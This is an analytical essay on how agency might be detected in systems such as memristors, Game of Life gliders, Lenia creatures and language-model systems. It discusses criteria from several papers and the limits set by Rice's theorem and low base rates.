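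They simulated one system from each class. The first is a switch that alternates between two gains. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it. The third is a memristor that slowly adjusts the strength and baseline of its input according to its own recent activity, much as sensory receptors do. They compared input and output in three ways.

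| Measure | Switch | Memristor | Adaptive memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against a regularly repeating input | Two fixed gains | A loop that repeats | A loop that drifts |
| Gain over short periods as the input speeds up | Constant | Settles to a constant | Falls, then rises clearly |
| Delay when the input changes sign | None | Small and constant | Grows steadily |

A loop indicates memory, because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. A drifting loop indicates that the relation between input and output is changing.

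These measures separate the three simulated systems well, but all of them compare inputs with outputs, even though Kagan and colleagues object to relying on behaviour. A lookup table that reproduced the adaptive memristor's outputs would therefore get the same results. To show that a system belongs to Class III, we would need to examine how it works.

Thermostats also cause a problem, because Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both simply switch on and off. By their equations, a real on/off thermostat seems to belong in Class II, since we can't recover the temperature from knowing only that the heating is on. The simulated switch doesn't settle the question, because a clock controls it, not the temperature. Thermostats don't qualify as agents in either class, but the overlap suggests that the classes are hard to apply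 even to very simple devices.

### A network whose weights no longer change

Applying the classes to trained networks is harder still. Suppose a chess network chooses each move from the current position alone, and its weights no longer change. The same position always gives the same probabilities for each move, so the network is in Class II and can't be an agent. During training it was in Class III, because the results of its moves changed its weights. A network whose training stopped just before a game would play that game exactly as well as one whose training stopped just after it, but by this criterion only the second could be an agent during the game.

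Recurrent networks, which carry some of their internal activity from one step to the next, are harder to classify. Kagan and colleagues list them in Class III without saying whether their weights have to change. Even with fixed weights, such a network can respond differently to the same input because of its earlier activity, like the network that adapts when its controls are reversed. But the rule that governs its activity stays the same, and Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II for the same reason.

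The difficulty arises because we can redescribe any Class III system as a Class II system with a larger memory. If we count T_t as part of the system's memory, one fixed rule determines both its next output and its next memory. The adaptive memristor also follows fixed equations, including those for its adjustments. Whether it changes its transformation or just its state therefore depends on which quantities we call parameters. We could reserve that word for quantities that change slowly, but we would then need to specify how slowly.

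This matters for the claim that agents must be in Class III. If the connections in a person's brain stopped changing for a minute while she crossed a busy road, her neurons would still be active, so she could presumably watch the traffic, wait and change her mind. It would be odd to say she wasn't an agent for that minute. If her changing neural activity is enough to put her in Class III, a recurrent network with fixed weights should be there too. Otherwise, Class III doesn't seem to be necessary for agency.

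Engineers can resume a network's training, so a defender cannot distinguish her from the network by appealing to her capacity to learn, which she would regain afterwards. The claim is more plausible if it means that an agent's past activity must be able to affect how it responds, whether through its weights or its memory. This version still excludes the thermostat and the simplest chess network, but it admits the ordinary memristor, so it excludes less than Kagan and colleagues intended.

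### Agency as autonomous internal dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, propose two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for agency. First, a system must form a loop between its small parts and its large-scale state. In one half, which they call internal coarse-graining, the system itself compresses the details of its parts into a few large-scale variables. In the other half, downward causation, those variables limit what the parts do next. They consider this compatible with physical law. A cell membrane, for example, affects reactions inside the cell just by keeping the chemicals together. Second, the system must generate these limits itself instead of getting them from a designer.

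The bacterium *E. coli* illustrates the loop. Oxygen often runs short soon after the temperature rises, and the bacterium responds to warmth by turning down its respiration genes. It acts on an anticipated state, which may differ from what happens. Horibe and Suzuki call this difference the internal gap and think that agents use it to correct themselves. They also describe an external gap between how the system works and an observer's model of it as pursuing some goal.

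| System | Compresses its own details | Large-scale state limits the parts | Generates its own limits | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No | No |
| Mechanical governor that regulates an engine's speed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Network that learns to compress images | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network that plans with a learned world model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
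| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fullest |

Horibe and Suzuki also consider Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors connect directly to their motors. Such a vehicle can seem to seek out a light, but they think its goal exists only in the observer's description, because nothing inside the vehicle forms the loop. By the same reasoning, a lookup table isn't an agent, since it doesn't compress anything.

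The planning network is the most revealing case because it has the whole loop. Horibe and Suzuki exclude it because people chose the objective that shaped it. Their main evidence that bacteria are different is an experiment in which researchers reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, and the bacteria evolved to weaken their response to warmth. But that change took generations, and no single bacterium had to revise what it anticipated. Engineers could reverse a relation in a network's training data and get a similar change. The experiment shows that selection can reshape a bacterium's internal workings, as training can reshape a network's, but not that the bacterium generates its own limits in a way the network does not.

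The external gap doesn't separate them either. Horibe and Suzuki accept that a bacterium would still be an agent even if a biologist one day described it completely. They say that the gap concerns how a system is organised, and that a failure of prediction alone is not enough. Their exclusion of the network therefore depends on where its organisation came from, which raises the same problem as Jaeger's argument about goals that people supply. If Horibe and Suzuki instead judged a system by what it does now to maintain itself, they could perhaps exclude the network because it would keep running whether or not its predictions were right.

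## How the criteria judge simulated creatures and language-model systems

Horibe and Suzuki exclude the planning network because people chose its objective. Nobody chose an objective for the glider. Conway chose the rule of the Game of Life, which happens to produce gliders. If a chosen objective were the only thing that disqualified a system from agency, the glider would be a better candidate than the network, although it does far less.

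### Where a glider ends

It is natural to identify a glider with its five live cells. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer argues that this leaves out most of it, because the live cells produce the glider's next shape only if the other cells around them are dead. The live cells, in turn, help to determine what happens to those dead cells. Beer therefore includes every dead cell that touches a live one:

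```
  o o o
  o # o o
o o o # o
o # # # o
o o o o o
```

Here # is a live cell and o is a dead cell that belongs to the glider. The 17 dead cells form a kind of boundary. This boundary follows from the glider's organisational closure, which means that its parts are involved in processes that keep remaking the same arrangement.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul work out these processes in full in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They define a process as the rule acting on one cell and its neighbours to bring the cell to life, kill it, keep it alive or keep it dead. The result helps to determine which processes happen next. The complete network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two processes affect nothing else in the network, because they involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. Beer and colleagues can recover how the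 cells fit together in space from the links alone.

This is good evidence that the glider's boundary is more than an observer's impression. However, the network came from following a glider that someone had already picked out. Biehl considers Beer's work one of the most complete attempts at a formal definition of agents, but notes that it doesn't define in general which structures are entities. A general definition would have to cover cases where closure breaks down briefly or one closed structure turns into another.

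Stationary patterns can also have closure. In a block, each of the four live cells has three live neighbours and so survives, while each dead cell around them has at most two and so stays dead. The block remakes itself at every step, as the glider does, but does nothing else.

### What a glider can survive

Twenty-four cells surround the glider, so its immediate surroundings can take 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) patterns. Beer tried all of them on each of the glider's two shapes. He found that 99.57% of the patterns destroy the glider at the next step for one shape, and 99.87% for the other.

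The remaining patterns fall into six classes. In two of them, the glider continues unaffected. In the other four, it survives but ends up in a different arrangement than it otherwise would have, and it may change direction. Maturana and Varela use the term "cognitive domain" for all the interactions that a self-producing system can go through without losing its identity. Beer admits that this is an unusual use of "cognitive" and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

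The percentages that make gliders look very fragile give every pattern equal weight, and a typical pattern has about 12 live cells out of 24. The Game of Life is usually much emptier. Over a wide range of random starts, Beer found that only about 2.9% of cells are live once the grid has settled down. If each surrounding cell were live with that probability, independently of the others, all 24 would be dead about 49% of the time. Live cells actually occur in clumps, so this isn't an estimate of a glider's real chances, but it does show that how robust something is depends on which disturbances it is likely to meet.

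A glider also does nothing to improve its chances of survival. Some theorists say that organisms sense whether they are getting closer to the limits of what they can survive, and respond accordingly. Beer and colleagues point out that a glider responds only to its own state and immediate surroundings, while its survival also depends on cells further out. A disturbance that turns a glider could just as easily send it towards a block as away from one. Although a glider has something like individuality, it therefore seems to fail Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent regulate its interactions by a norm.

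Even a glider's individuality depends partly on a choice, because the exact rules of the Game of Life don't determine what counts as its death. Beer and colleagues count a glider as dead if anything disrupts its network at all. They note that one could instead count it as alive if it re-formed immediately, which would change the set of disturbances it can survive.

### Searching for tougher creatures

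If the glider's fragility is the problem, a sturdier pattern might do better. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for one in Lenia, a family of cellular automata in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being live or dead. At each step, every cell changes in the same way:

1. The program takes a weighted sum of the values of the cells around it.
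2. A growth function turns this sum into an increase or a decrease.
3. The program adds the change to the cell's value and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Hamon and colleagues used ten rules of this kind at once, with a total of 132 adjustable numbers. They also adjusted the starting pattern, a square of 40 by 40 cells. Most settings produce patterns that die out or spread everywhere. Moving patterns are especially delicate because they have to grow at the front as fast as they die away at the back.

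The researchers added disk-shaped obstacles that destroy any matter that enters them. A creature in this world has no sensors, so it can detect an obstacle only through damage to its body. People had already found moving patterns in Lenia by hand, but these often died when they hit an obstacle.

The search for better ones worked as follows:

1. Try 40 random settings and record where the pattern ends up in each case.
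2. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached.
3. Take the earlier setting that came closest and adjust it, many times over, so that after 50 steps the grid looks more like a disk of matter at the target.
4. Test the new setting with obstacles in random places, record where the pattern ends up, and return to the second step.

Each search repeated the last three steps 120 times. Only the far half of the grid contained obstacles, so the search first had to find patterns that could move and then ones that could also get through the obstacles.

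Hamon and colleagues require a sensorimotor agent to form its own body, maintain its own individuality and behave functionally in its environment. In practice, they apply three tests. The matter must stay together as a single lump for a long time without vanishing or exploding, the lump must travel a minimum distance, and it must survive at least 95% of its trials among obstacles. Each creature gets 50 trials of 2,000 steps, so it can fail at most two. Each trial has 23 obstacles in random places and one in the creature's path.

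They ran the search ten times and compared it with trying random settings, using about the same number of simulations.

| | Search | Random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Stable moving patterns that survived at least 95% of trials | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten searches found at least one pattern that passed all three tests. The patterns from the searches also moved faster among obstacles than the random ones.

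The researchers then put the ten best creatures through 45 harder tests. Nearly all survived with up to 48 obstacles, and all survived when cells updated at random times instead of simultaneously. They also coped with moderate noise and large changes in size, although some died when shrunk to 0.15 of their original scale. Fast-moving obstacles killed many, as did some changes to the starting pattern, such as replacing it with a small symmetrical disk.

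### Agents, or whatever the search rewarded

The search rewarded a pattern for being in a certain place after 50 steps. The creatures can also survive for 2,000 steps, cope with noise and work at a different size, none of which the search directly rewarded. The obstacle trials are weaker evidence of abilities beyond those rewarded, because they resemble the conditions of the search.

Some of the unrewarded behaviour may still be a side effect of the reward. When Hamon and colleagues put several copies of a creature in one grid, many kept their separate bodies, even though their cells were identical and the search had only used one creature at a time. The researchers suspect that the search, by penalising patterns that grew too large, produced creatures that suppress any extra growth nearby, including their neighbours'. If so, a general limit on size explains behaviour that looks like defence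 against a rival.

The 20 random patterns that passed had not been rewarded for anything. They make up two thirds of the 30 stable moving patterns that random settings produced, whereas only 54% of those from the search passed. The sample of 30 is small, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the search, because its total includes patterns from its early stages, before it had reached the obstacles. But the result suggests that the search was mainly good at finding patterns that move, and that patterns that move steadily in Lenia are often sturdy as well. If passing the three tests is enough for agency, about one random setting in 6,000 produces an agent.

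Some things outside Lenia would also pass similar tests. A rubber ball rolling down a wooded hillside stays in one piece, travels some distance and survives hitting the trees. Unlike the ball, the creature continually rebuilds its own body, but the tests don't measure this. The tests can leave it out only because nothing in Lenia can move without rebuilding itself. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are specific to their system and that future work should consider more general measures.

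Their change in terminology reflects this. In their 2024 preprint, they called the first test an "empirical agency filter" and counted any pattern that passed it as an agent, even if it never moved. In the published version, they call the same test a "stable soliton filter", a soliton being a pattern that keeps its shape, and reserve "sensorimotor agent" for patterns that pass all three tests. The numbers of patterns are the same in both versions.

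In one experiment, the researchers erased part of a creature with no obstacles present, and the creature grew back and changed direction. Obstacles do the same kind of damage, so a creature avoids them because repairing its body happens to turn it. This need not count against the creature, since a bacterium's steering is also a fairly simple mechanism. Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion depends on whether the creature would respond differently if turning had different consequences. If every turn led straight into another obstacle, the creature would presumably keep turning until it died, because its rules are fixed. Running the search again in that world would find creatures that did something else. The creature alone would therefore not count as an agent, but the creature and the search together might, as with the thermostat and its designers.

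In another experiment, Hamon and colleagues steered a creature by making it follow a moving disk. They did this by trying out new laws for how the disk affects the creature's cells until they found one that attracted it. The creature didn't learn to follow the disk, so the experiment doesn't show that the creatures can adapt.

Boundary criteria don't help much here either. Beer and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to extend their method from the Game of Life to continuous systems such as Lenia, which have no grid of separate processes to link together. A Markov blanket is easier to find but much less informative because one can be drawn anywhere, which was also the problem with Pearson's empty disks. In the Game of Life, a cell affects only its neighbours at each step. If the starting cells are independent, then given the complete history of a band two cells thick, the cells inside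 it are independent of those outside, whether or not the band surrounds a glider. The same reasoning applies to Lenia, but the band would have to be thicker because cells affect others further away.

The search therefore found individuals that are considerably sturdier than the glider. It is harder to say whether they have norms of their own. They recover from damage in ways that keep them going, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require. But Lenia has no food or energy that could run out, so a creature in an empty grid doesn't have to do anything to survive. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food, and conditions that would reward a creature for remembering past disturbances and anticipating new ones. A creature that had to choose between feeding and avoiding damage would be a much better test.

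### Which part of a language-model system would be the agent

With simulated creatures, it is fairly clear what we are judging, even if the exact boundary is uncertain. With language models, this is one of the main difficulties. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, by calculating how probable each possible next piece is and then choosing one, often partly at random. To make it do a longer task, such as repairing a website, programmers put it in a loop:

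1. A program gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as running a test or opening a file.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The program repeats this until the model reports that the task is finished.

Many such systems also save notes that they can retrieve later. People call the result an agent, but it is unclear which part of it they mean.

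| Candidate | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that training produced | They determine how the model responds to any text | They serve many people with conflicting tasks at once, and they stay the same throughout |
| One running copy | It does the computing | It may exist for only one reply, and another machine may produce the next |
| The conversation | It contains the task and everything that has happened | It can't do anything by itself, and anyone with access can edit it |
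| The whole assembly | It can act, remember and correct its mistakes | Someone has to decide whether the files, the tools and the user are parts of it |

Suppose someone copies the record halfway through the repair and lets both copies continue. One rewrites the site's code, and the other restores an old backup. If the agent is the weights, there was one agent throughout, and it did two incompatible things. If the agent is the conversation, one agent became two. Splitting doesn't rule out agency, since a bacterium also becomes two when it divides, but it means we can't count agents the way we count people and cats, which never split.

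Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, set out four conditions that anything must meet before we can call it an agent:

- **Identifiability.** There are clear criteria for what the agent is and a way to check whether something meets them. An observer can also tell the agent's effects from those of its surroundings and of other agents.
- **Continuity.** It remains the same agent from one moment to the next, although it must also be able to change.
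- **Persistence.** We can recognise it as the same agent when it runs again, and small disturbances don't turn it into something else.
- **Consistency.** Descriptions of it don't contradict each other, and its actions fit its objectives.

In the website example, continuity requires that one agent does the whole repair on Monday, and persistence requires that the same agent is at work when someone restarts the system on Tuesday. Perrier and Bennett consider the conditions necessary but not sufficient for agency, and they note that things other than agents also meet them. A stone, for example, probably meets at least the first three, except for the requirement that it be able to change.

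They argue that language models have four properties that make these conditions hard to meet. A model is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier exchanges. Its output is partly random. Small changes in wording can greatly change its answers. And it interacts with the world only through text or similar data, so it receives a description of a broken website instead of encountering the website itself.

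These arguments are strongest for a model that answers one question without memory or tools. Perrier and Bennett point out that we can't tell from a single question and answer whether the supposed agent is distinct from the model, the user's prompt or whatever the text describes. If we ask again, we may get a contradictory answer, and we have no way to know whether the same agent gave both.

### Does the record make a difference?

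Perrier and Bennett agree that adding a record of earlier exchanges makes conversations more coherent, but they say the model itself is still stateless. Any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects and summarises the earlier text, and if part of it goes missing, the system may forget or reverse its decisions.

That is a good reason not to identify the agent with the model, but a much weaker reason not to identify it with the whole assembly, whose state includes the record. A person with severe memory loss might rely on a notebook in a similar way. If somebody tore out a page, she might undo her own work, but she would still be an agent. The comparison is imperfect because we can recognise her by her body, even without the notebook. The assembly has nothing comparable, and engineers can replace its model, tools and notes one after another.

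The randomness also seems less serious than Perrier and Bennett suggest. In the absent-minded driver problem, choosing at random was the best way to reach the goal. The website system might write different code each time we ran it, just as different electricians might wire the same house differently. It would be more worrying if some runs repaired the site and others, with the same instructions, started redesigning it. To test persistence, we should compare what the runs try to achieve, not just what they write.

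Sensitivity to wording is a greater problem for the same reason. If a trivial change in the instructions changes the system's goal as well as its method, there may be no stable goal to attribute to it. The studies of this sensitivity that Perrier and Bennett cite date from 2021 to 2024, so they may not describe current models well. However, the 2026 experiments described earlier, on a language-model agent in a changing environment, also found that irrelevant features that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour.

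The objection about text resembles Jaeger's claim that algorithms live in a small world and has the same weakness, since bacteria also get only limited information. Perrier and Bennett are right that a description can be ambiguous or deliberately misleading, but a system can still act on such a description, even if it is hard to act well.

Their own argument also suggests a way to solve the identity problem. They accept that corporations have no bodies and get a stable identity from institutions such as the law. The operators of a language-model system could likewise adopt a rule, for example that it remains the same agent as long as one record continues under one account. Such a rule might be enough to hold someone responsible for what the system does. It would not satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues, because people would still decide what counts as one agent.

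### Whether these systems are agents

Perrier and Bennett claim that language-model agents struggle to meet the criteria for agency, whichever we choose. This seems too strong, since language-model systems easily meet the textbook definition of an agent, which thermostats also meet.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* criticizes this looseness. At one AI conference, one paper used "agents" for language models that make medical decisions together, while another used the word for programs that learn to play hide and seek. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools, whereas LangChain applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become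 a "noise term".

The paper's stricter requirements still allow some language-model systems to count as agents. A basic chatbot fails because it only turns inputs into outputs. The website system could pass because it makes lasting changes to the site, plans over several steps and keeps an up-to-date record of what it has done. Getting its task from someone else doesn't disqualify it. Systems that pass then get a grade on each of five dimensions, including how coherent they stay over time.

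But this doesn't settle the philosophical question, nor is it meant to. The paper uses the term "agenticness" to avoid "agency", which it treats as a capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework. Someone could therefore accept that the website system is an agent in this practical sense and still deny that it has agency.

The causal criterion gives a stronger reason to say yes. Suppose that the command that normally restarts the site shuts it down on this server. A system that tries the command, reads the error message and finds another way has changed its policy because its action had a different effect. Without the record, each new reply would start from the same position, and the model might give the same command again. The assembly can therefore pass a test that the model alone would fail.

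Some of the disagreement may arise because people who emphasise that language models are stateless are describing the model alone, while people who emphasise planning and self-correction are describing the larger system built around it, so both can be right.

The objections based on living organisms would remain even if everyone agreed to judge the assembly. It doesn't produce or repair the computers it runs on, and failing to fix the website matters to the site's owner but doesn't threaten the system's survival. Jaeger would say that the system only imitates agency, but this won't convince anyone who thinks an agent's goals can come from others.

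Researchers have run few of the relevant tests on gliders, Lenia creatures or language-model systems, so most of these verdicts are based on what each family of criteria requires.

| Criteria based on | Glider | Lenia creature | Language-model system (whole assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living organisms | No. It remakes itself but does not regulate what happens to it. | Undecided. It rebuilds itself after damage, but it may not have a norm of its own. | No. People decide where it ends, keep it running and give it its tasks. |
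| Boundaries and free energy | Undecided. It has a blanket, but so does any other patch of the grid, and nobody has shown that its inside tracks its outside. | Undecided, for the same reasons. | Undecided. The answer depends on whether the files, tools and user count as inside. |
| Behaviour | No. A short rule predicts its path, and a goal adds nothing. | Undecided. Nobody has compared how well goals and rules predict its movements. | Probably yes. Its task helps to predict what it does, though irrelevant details can also affect it. |
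| Causal experiments | No. It would move in the same way whatever its movement achieved. | Probably not by itself. The search that produced it would adapt, but its own rules are fixed. | Yes, if it changes its approach when its actions have different effects. The weights alone would not. |
| Internal structure | No. It has no model of its surroundings and no plan. | Probably not. It reacts to damage, and there is no evidence that it anticipates any. | Undecided. Good performance on many goals would show that it encodes a model of the world, but not that it plans with it. |

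## Whether one method could recognise every agent that could be built

The criteria give conflicting verdicts on language-model systems, and most of them leave the Lenia creatures undecided. A single method that recognised every agent, including kinds that nobody has built yet, would settle such cases. But the following argument, the argument from generality, suggests that no such method can rest on a natural principle, such as organisms' need for energy:

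1. A detection method should not miss any possible agent.
2. People can build agents that lack the features natural agents owe to metabolism, natural selection or scarcity.
3. A natural principle either holds of everything that persists, so it does not pick out agents, or holds only of natural things, so it misses built agents.
4. Therefore, no criterion that rests on a natural principle is both complete, meaning that it misses no agents, and discriminating, meaning that it excludes most other things.

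The conclusion applies only to criteria based on what a system is made of. It does not cover Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion, for example, which depends on whether a system adapts.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) raises a similar dilemma for one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a machine that can solve any problem. If there are no limits on the problems, they include some that no computer can solve. If we limit the problems, the definition depends mostly on the limits we choose, and calling the machine universal means little more than that it is good at the problems on our list. Anyone who wants to detect every agent also has to say which systems "every" covers.

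### Limiting the scope

Most sciences are not meant to cover everything that could exist. A guide to British birds can leave out penguins without being defective, and a science of natural agents could have a similarly limited scope.

This is a good answer to the demand that a method miss no possible agent, as long as people can tell when a case is outside the method's scope. Someone who sees an escaped flamingo in Norfolk should conclude that the guide does not cover it, not that it isn't a bird. A method designed for organisms clearly applies to a bacterium, which has ancestors and a known chemistry, but it is much harder to tell whether it applies to a pattern in a simulation or a robot that repairs itself.

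Some researchers also have reasons to want more generality. Biehl wants to understand how a world whose laws fix everything that happens can contain agents at all. He starts with very simple worlds because he sees no need for complicated ones until we know simple ones are not enough. A definition limited to organisms would not help him, because it would assume much of what he wants to explain.

Even a very general method has to take account of the laws of the world it searches. Biehl considers a measure by Hector Zenil and others that rates a pattern by how often randomly chosen programs would produce it. The measure gives a pattern the same rating in every world, but Biehl thinks a pattern could be an agent under one set of laws and an arbitrary arrangement under another. For example, a glider, a pattern of five live cells, travels across the grid in the Game of Life, but the same pattern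 would vanish after one step under a rule that killed every cell.

### Whether built agents must resemble natural ones

A robot that has learned by trial and error to turn off a valve does not repair itself or reproduce, and it doesn't go hungry if it fails. If it is an agent, people can build agents without the features that organisms get from metabolism. Jaeger would deny that the robot is a proper agent, but only because he thinks a proper agent has to manufacture itself.

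A more interesting objection is that physical limits might force all capable agents to be alike in some ways. An agent with a finite memory has to ignore most of the detail in what it observes. According to the world-model theorems, an agent that can achieve many goals must encode a good deal of information about how its world works. People who build capable agents may therefore give them some of the same structure that evolution gave animals, whether or not they intend to.

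This is probably true, but it does not justify criteria based on metabolism, because competence does not require a robot to make its own parts. The shared structure also cannot serve as a criterion by itself, because a weather forecasting program has it too.

Selection and scarcity may also shape built agents more than the argument from generality assumes. Engineers who train a network keep the changes that improve its performance, and they have limited computing power. A method based on signs of selection might therefore recognise a trained robot. But it might also classify a hammer as an agent, because toolmakers have abandoned designs that worked badly over many centuries of making hammers.

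### Evidence without a definition

Some natural principles apply too widely. The free energy principle, on its broadest reading, covers stones. Biehl discusses another proposal based on persistence, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which one chooses a "heart" pattern and counts an agent as succeeding for as long as that pattern exists. He points out that laws that preserve the pattern are trivial to find, since every pattern lasts for ever under laws that never change any cell. He also notes that Friston's simulation is set up to find exactly one entity at every moment, so finding one is not evidence that it was there.

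But the claim that a natural principle must apply either to everything that persists or only to natural things overlooks the possibility that a principle holds for most natural agents, some built ones and a few other things. Such a principle would be a poor definition of agency but might still be good evidence for it. Doctors use fever in this way, since it makes infection more likely even though it can have other causes and not every infection produces it.

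The strength of such evidence depends on how much more common the sign is among agents than among non-agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of natural agents repair themselves after damage and only 8% of other natural things do. Finding self-repair then multiplies the odds that a natural thing is an agent by 80/8 = 10. If 10% of built agents and 8% of other machines repair themselves, finding self-repair in a machine multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

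This seems to me the most promising way to use natural principles, but it doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, because it means giving up on a natural principle that is both complete and discriminating. Researchers would also have to measure the strength of each sign again for built systems, which would require some built systems that they already agreed were agents.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* takes a related approach. Kagan and colleagues do not endorse any definition of agency, but think their condition is necessary under a range of plausible definitions. People who disagree about what agency is could therefore use the same test. This is an advantage, but the example of a network with fixed weights makes it doubtful that the condition is necessary.

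### Rice's theorem

Another limit applies even to criteria that have nothing to do with nature. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states Rice's theorem as follows: any non-trivial property of the behaviour of computer programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. A property is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it. For example, we can often see that a particular program adds 1 to any number it receives, but no procedure can tell whether this is true of every program it is given.

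Suppose that agency depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs are either both agents or both non-agents. Suppose too that a certain chess program is an agent and that a program that never produces any output is not. If we had a procedure that detected agency in every program, we could use it as follows:

1. Take any program p.
2. Write a new program that first runs p, without showing any of its output, and then plays chess if p ever finishes.
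3. If p finishes, the new program gives the same outputs as the chess program, so it is an agent. If p runs for ever, the new program never does anything, so it is not an agent.
4. Apply the procedure to the new program. Its verdict tells us whether p finishes.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. It follows that no procedure can detect agency in every program. A program could silently run another program and start playing chess only if that other program finishes. If a chess program is an agent and a program that stays silent forever is not, then a procedure that detected agency would also determine whether the other program finishes. If the silent program does count as an agent, the same proof works with a non-agent in place of the chess program.

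Robots do not fit this proof exactly, because they keep sensing and acting instead of producing one answer and stopping. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves a similar theorem for robots that take a limited time over each step and may never stop. The robots in the proof run p a few steps at a time in the background and change their behaviour if p finishes.

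Their theorem requires that if a robot that never acts lacks the property, so does a robot that acts for a while and then stops for ever. This makes sense for a property such as remaining an agent for ever, but not for having been an agent at some time, since a mouse that finds some cheese and later dies was still an agent. We can still get a similar result for the second property with a simpler robot. It does nothing while it runs the program p in the background, and starts to behave like a mouse only if p finishes. Whether the robot is ever an agent then depends on whether p finishes.

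Majumdar uses arguments of this kind to conclude that no computable procedure can correctly certify every case of AGI, even if the system being judged carries out the procedure itself. But his definition of AGI includes limits on resources such as time and memory, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) shows that Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to properties with such limits. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, but a speed requirement can distinguish two programs that give the same answers if one takes a second and the other takes a year.

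Fox suspects that intelligence is such a property, because we would think less of ChatGPT if it took a year to answer each question. The same is probably true of agency in many cases. A program that worked out how to catch a bird only after the bird had gone would fail as a hunter. Majumdar's conclusion may still be right, but it needs more support than Rice's theorem alone. Fox shows only that the theorem leaves the question open, not that a procedure exists.

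### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that classifies every program correctly, but, as Fox emphasises, it doesn't prevent us from judging particular programs. A method could avoid mistakes by answering "don't know" whenever it could not prove a verdict, though the theorem implies that it would have to leave some programs unclassified.

The theorem also does not apply to systems with a fixed, finite memory, which include every actual computer that can't use external storage. A controller with three bits of memory has eight possible states. If its only sensor has two possible readings, we can check all 16 combinations of state and reading to see what it does next. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that when finite machines of this kind can describe both a robot's behaviour and a property, a procedure can decide whether the robot has that property. But a controller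 with 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, which is too many to check one by one.

We can also ask about a limited period, such as whether a robot behaves like an agent for its first thousand steps. If each step takes a limited time and there are finitely many possible inputs, a procedure can answer this by trying them all. However, the result does not cover step 1,001. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no finite period of testing can always show how a robot will behave afterwards, even if the examiner can also read its program.

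Another possibility is to accept a method that is unreliable on some programs, though these might be programs that nobody would ever want to run. Letting the method toss coins would not remove the need for this. If a random method always finished and was right at least two thirds of the time on each program, an ordinary procedure could work through all the possible coin tosses and choose the more common answer. That procedure would be right about every program, which the theorem rules out.

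Finally, the theorem does not apply to criteria about a program's structure, which can distinguish a chess network from a lookup table that plays identically. Some structural questions are easy, such as whether a program is less than a million bits long, but others are as hard as any question about behaviour. For example, no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever use its planning module, because the program might use it only after p finishes. Fox likewise shows that a property partly about structure can be undecidable.

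People who build systems also have the advantage of choosing which programs to write. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend designing AI systems to guarantee the desired properties from the start, instead of trying to verify them later. Similarly, an engineer with an exact definition of agency could use only programs whose agency she could prove or disprove. But this would not help her judge a program written by somebody else, or a large network whose weights came from training.

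Rice's theorem seems a less serious obstacle than it first appears. The programs used in its proof are unusual, and agents would be very hard to detect even if we never encountered such programs.

### Searching for something rare

A more ordinary problem arises when agents are rare. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 systems is an agent, and that a method catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million systems, we should expect these results:

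| | Agents | Other systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged systems, about 1%, are agents. For half of the flagged systems to be agents, the method could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 non-agents, instead of 1 in 100.

The method is still useful, since a flagged system is about 98 times as likely to be an agent as one chosen at random. It is even better for ruling systems out, because only about one in a million unflagged systems is an agent.

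Orseau and colleagues initially give agents and devices a probability of 1/2 each. With that starting point, a system flagged by the method above would have a 99% chance of being an agent. In their experiment, the odds were about 940 to 1 that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon was an agent. If we had initially assumed that 1 in 10,000 such triangles was an agent, the same movements would give a probability of only about 9%. A starting probability of 1/2 may be reasonable for a system that someone already has reason to suspect is an agent, but not for every system in a large search.

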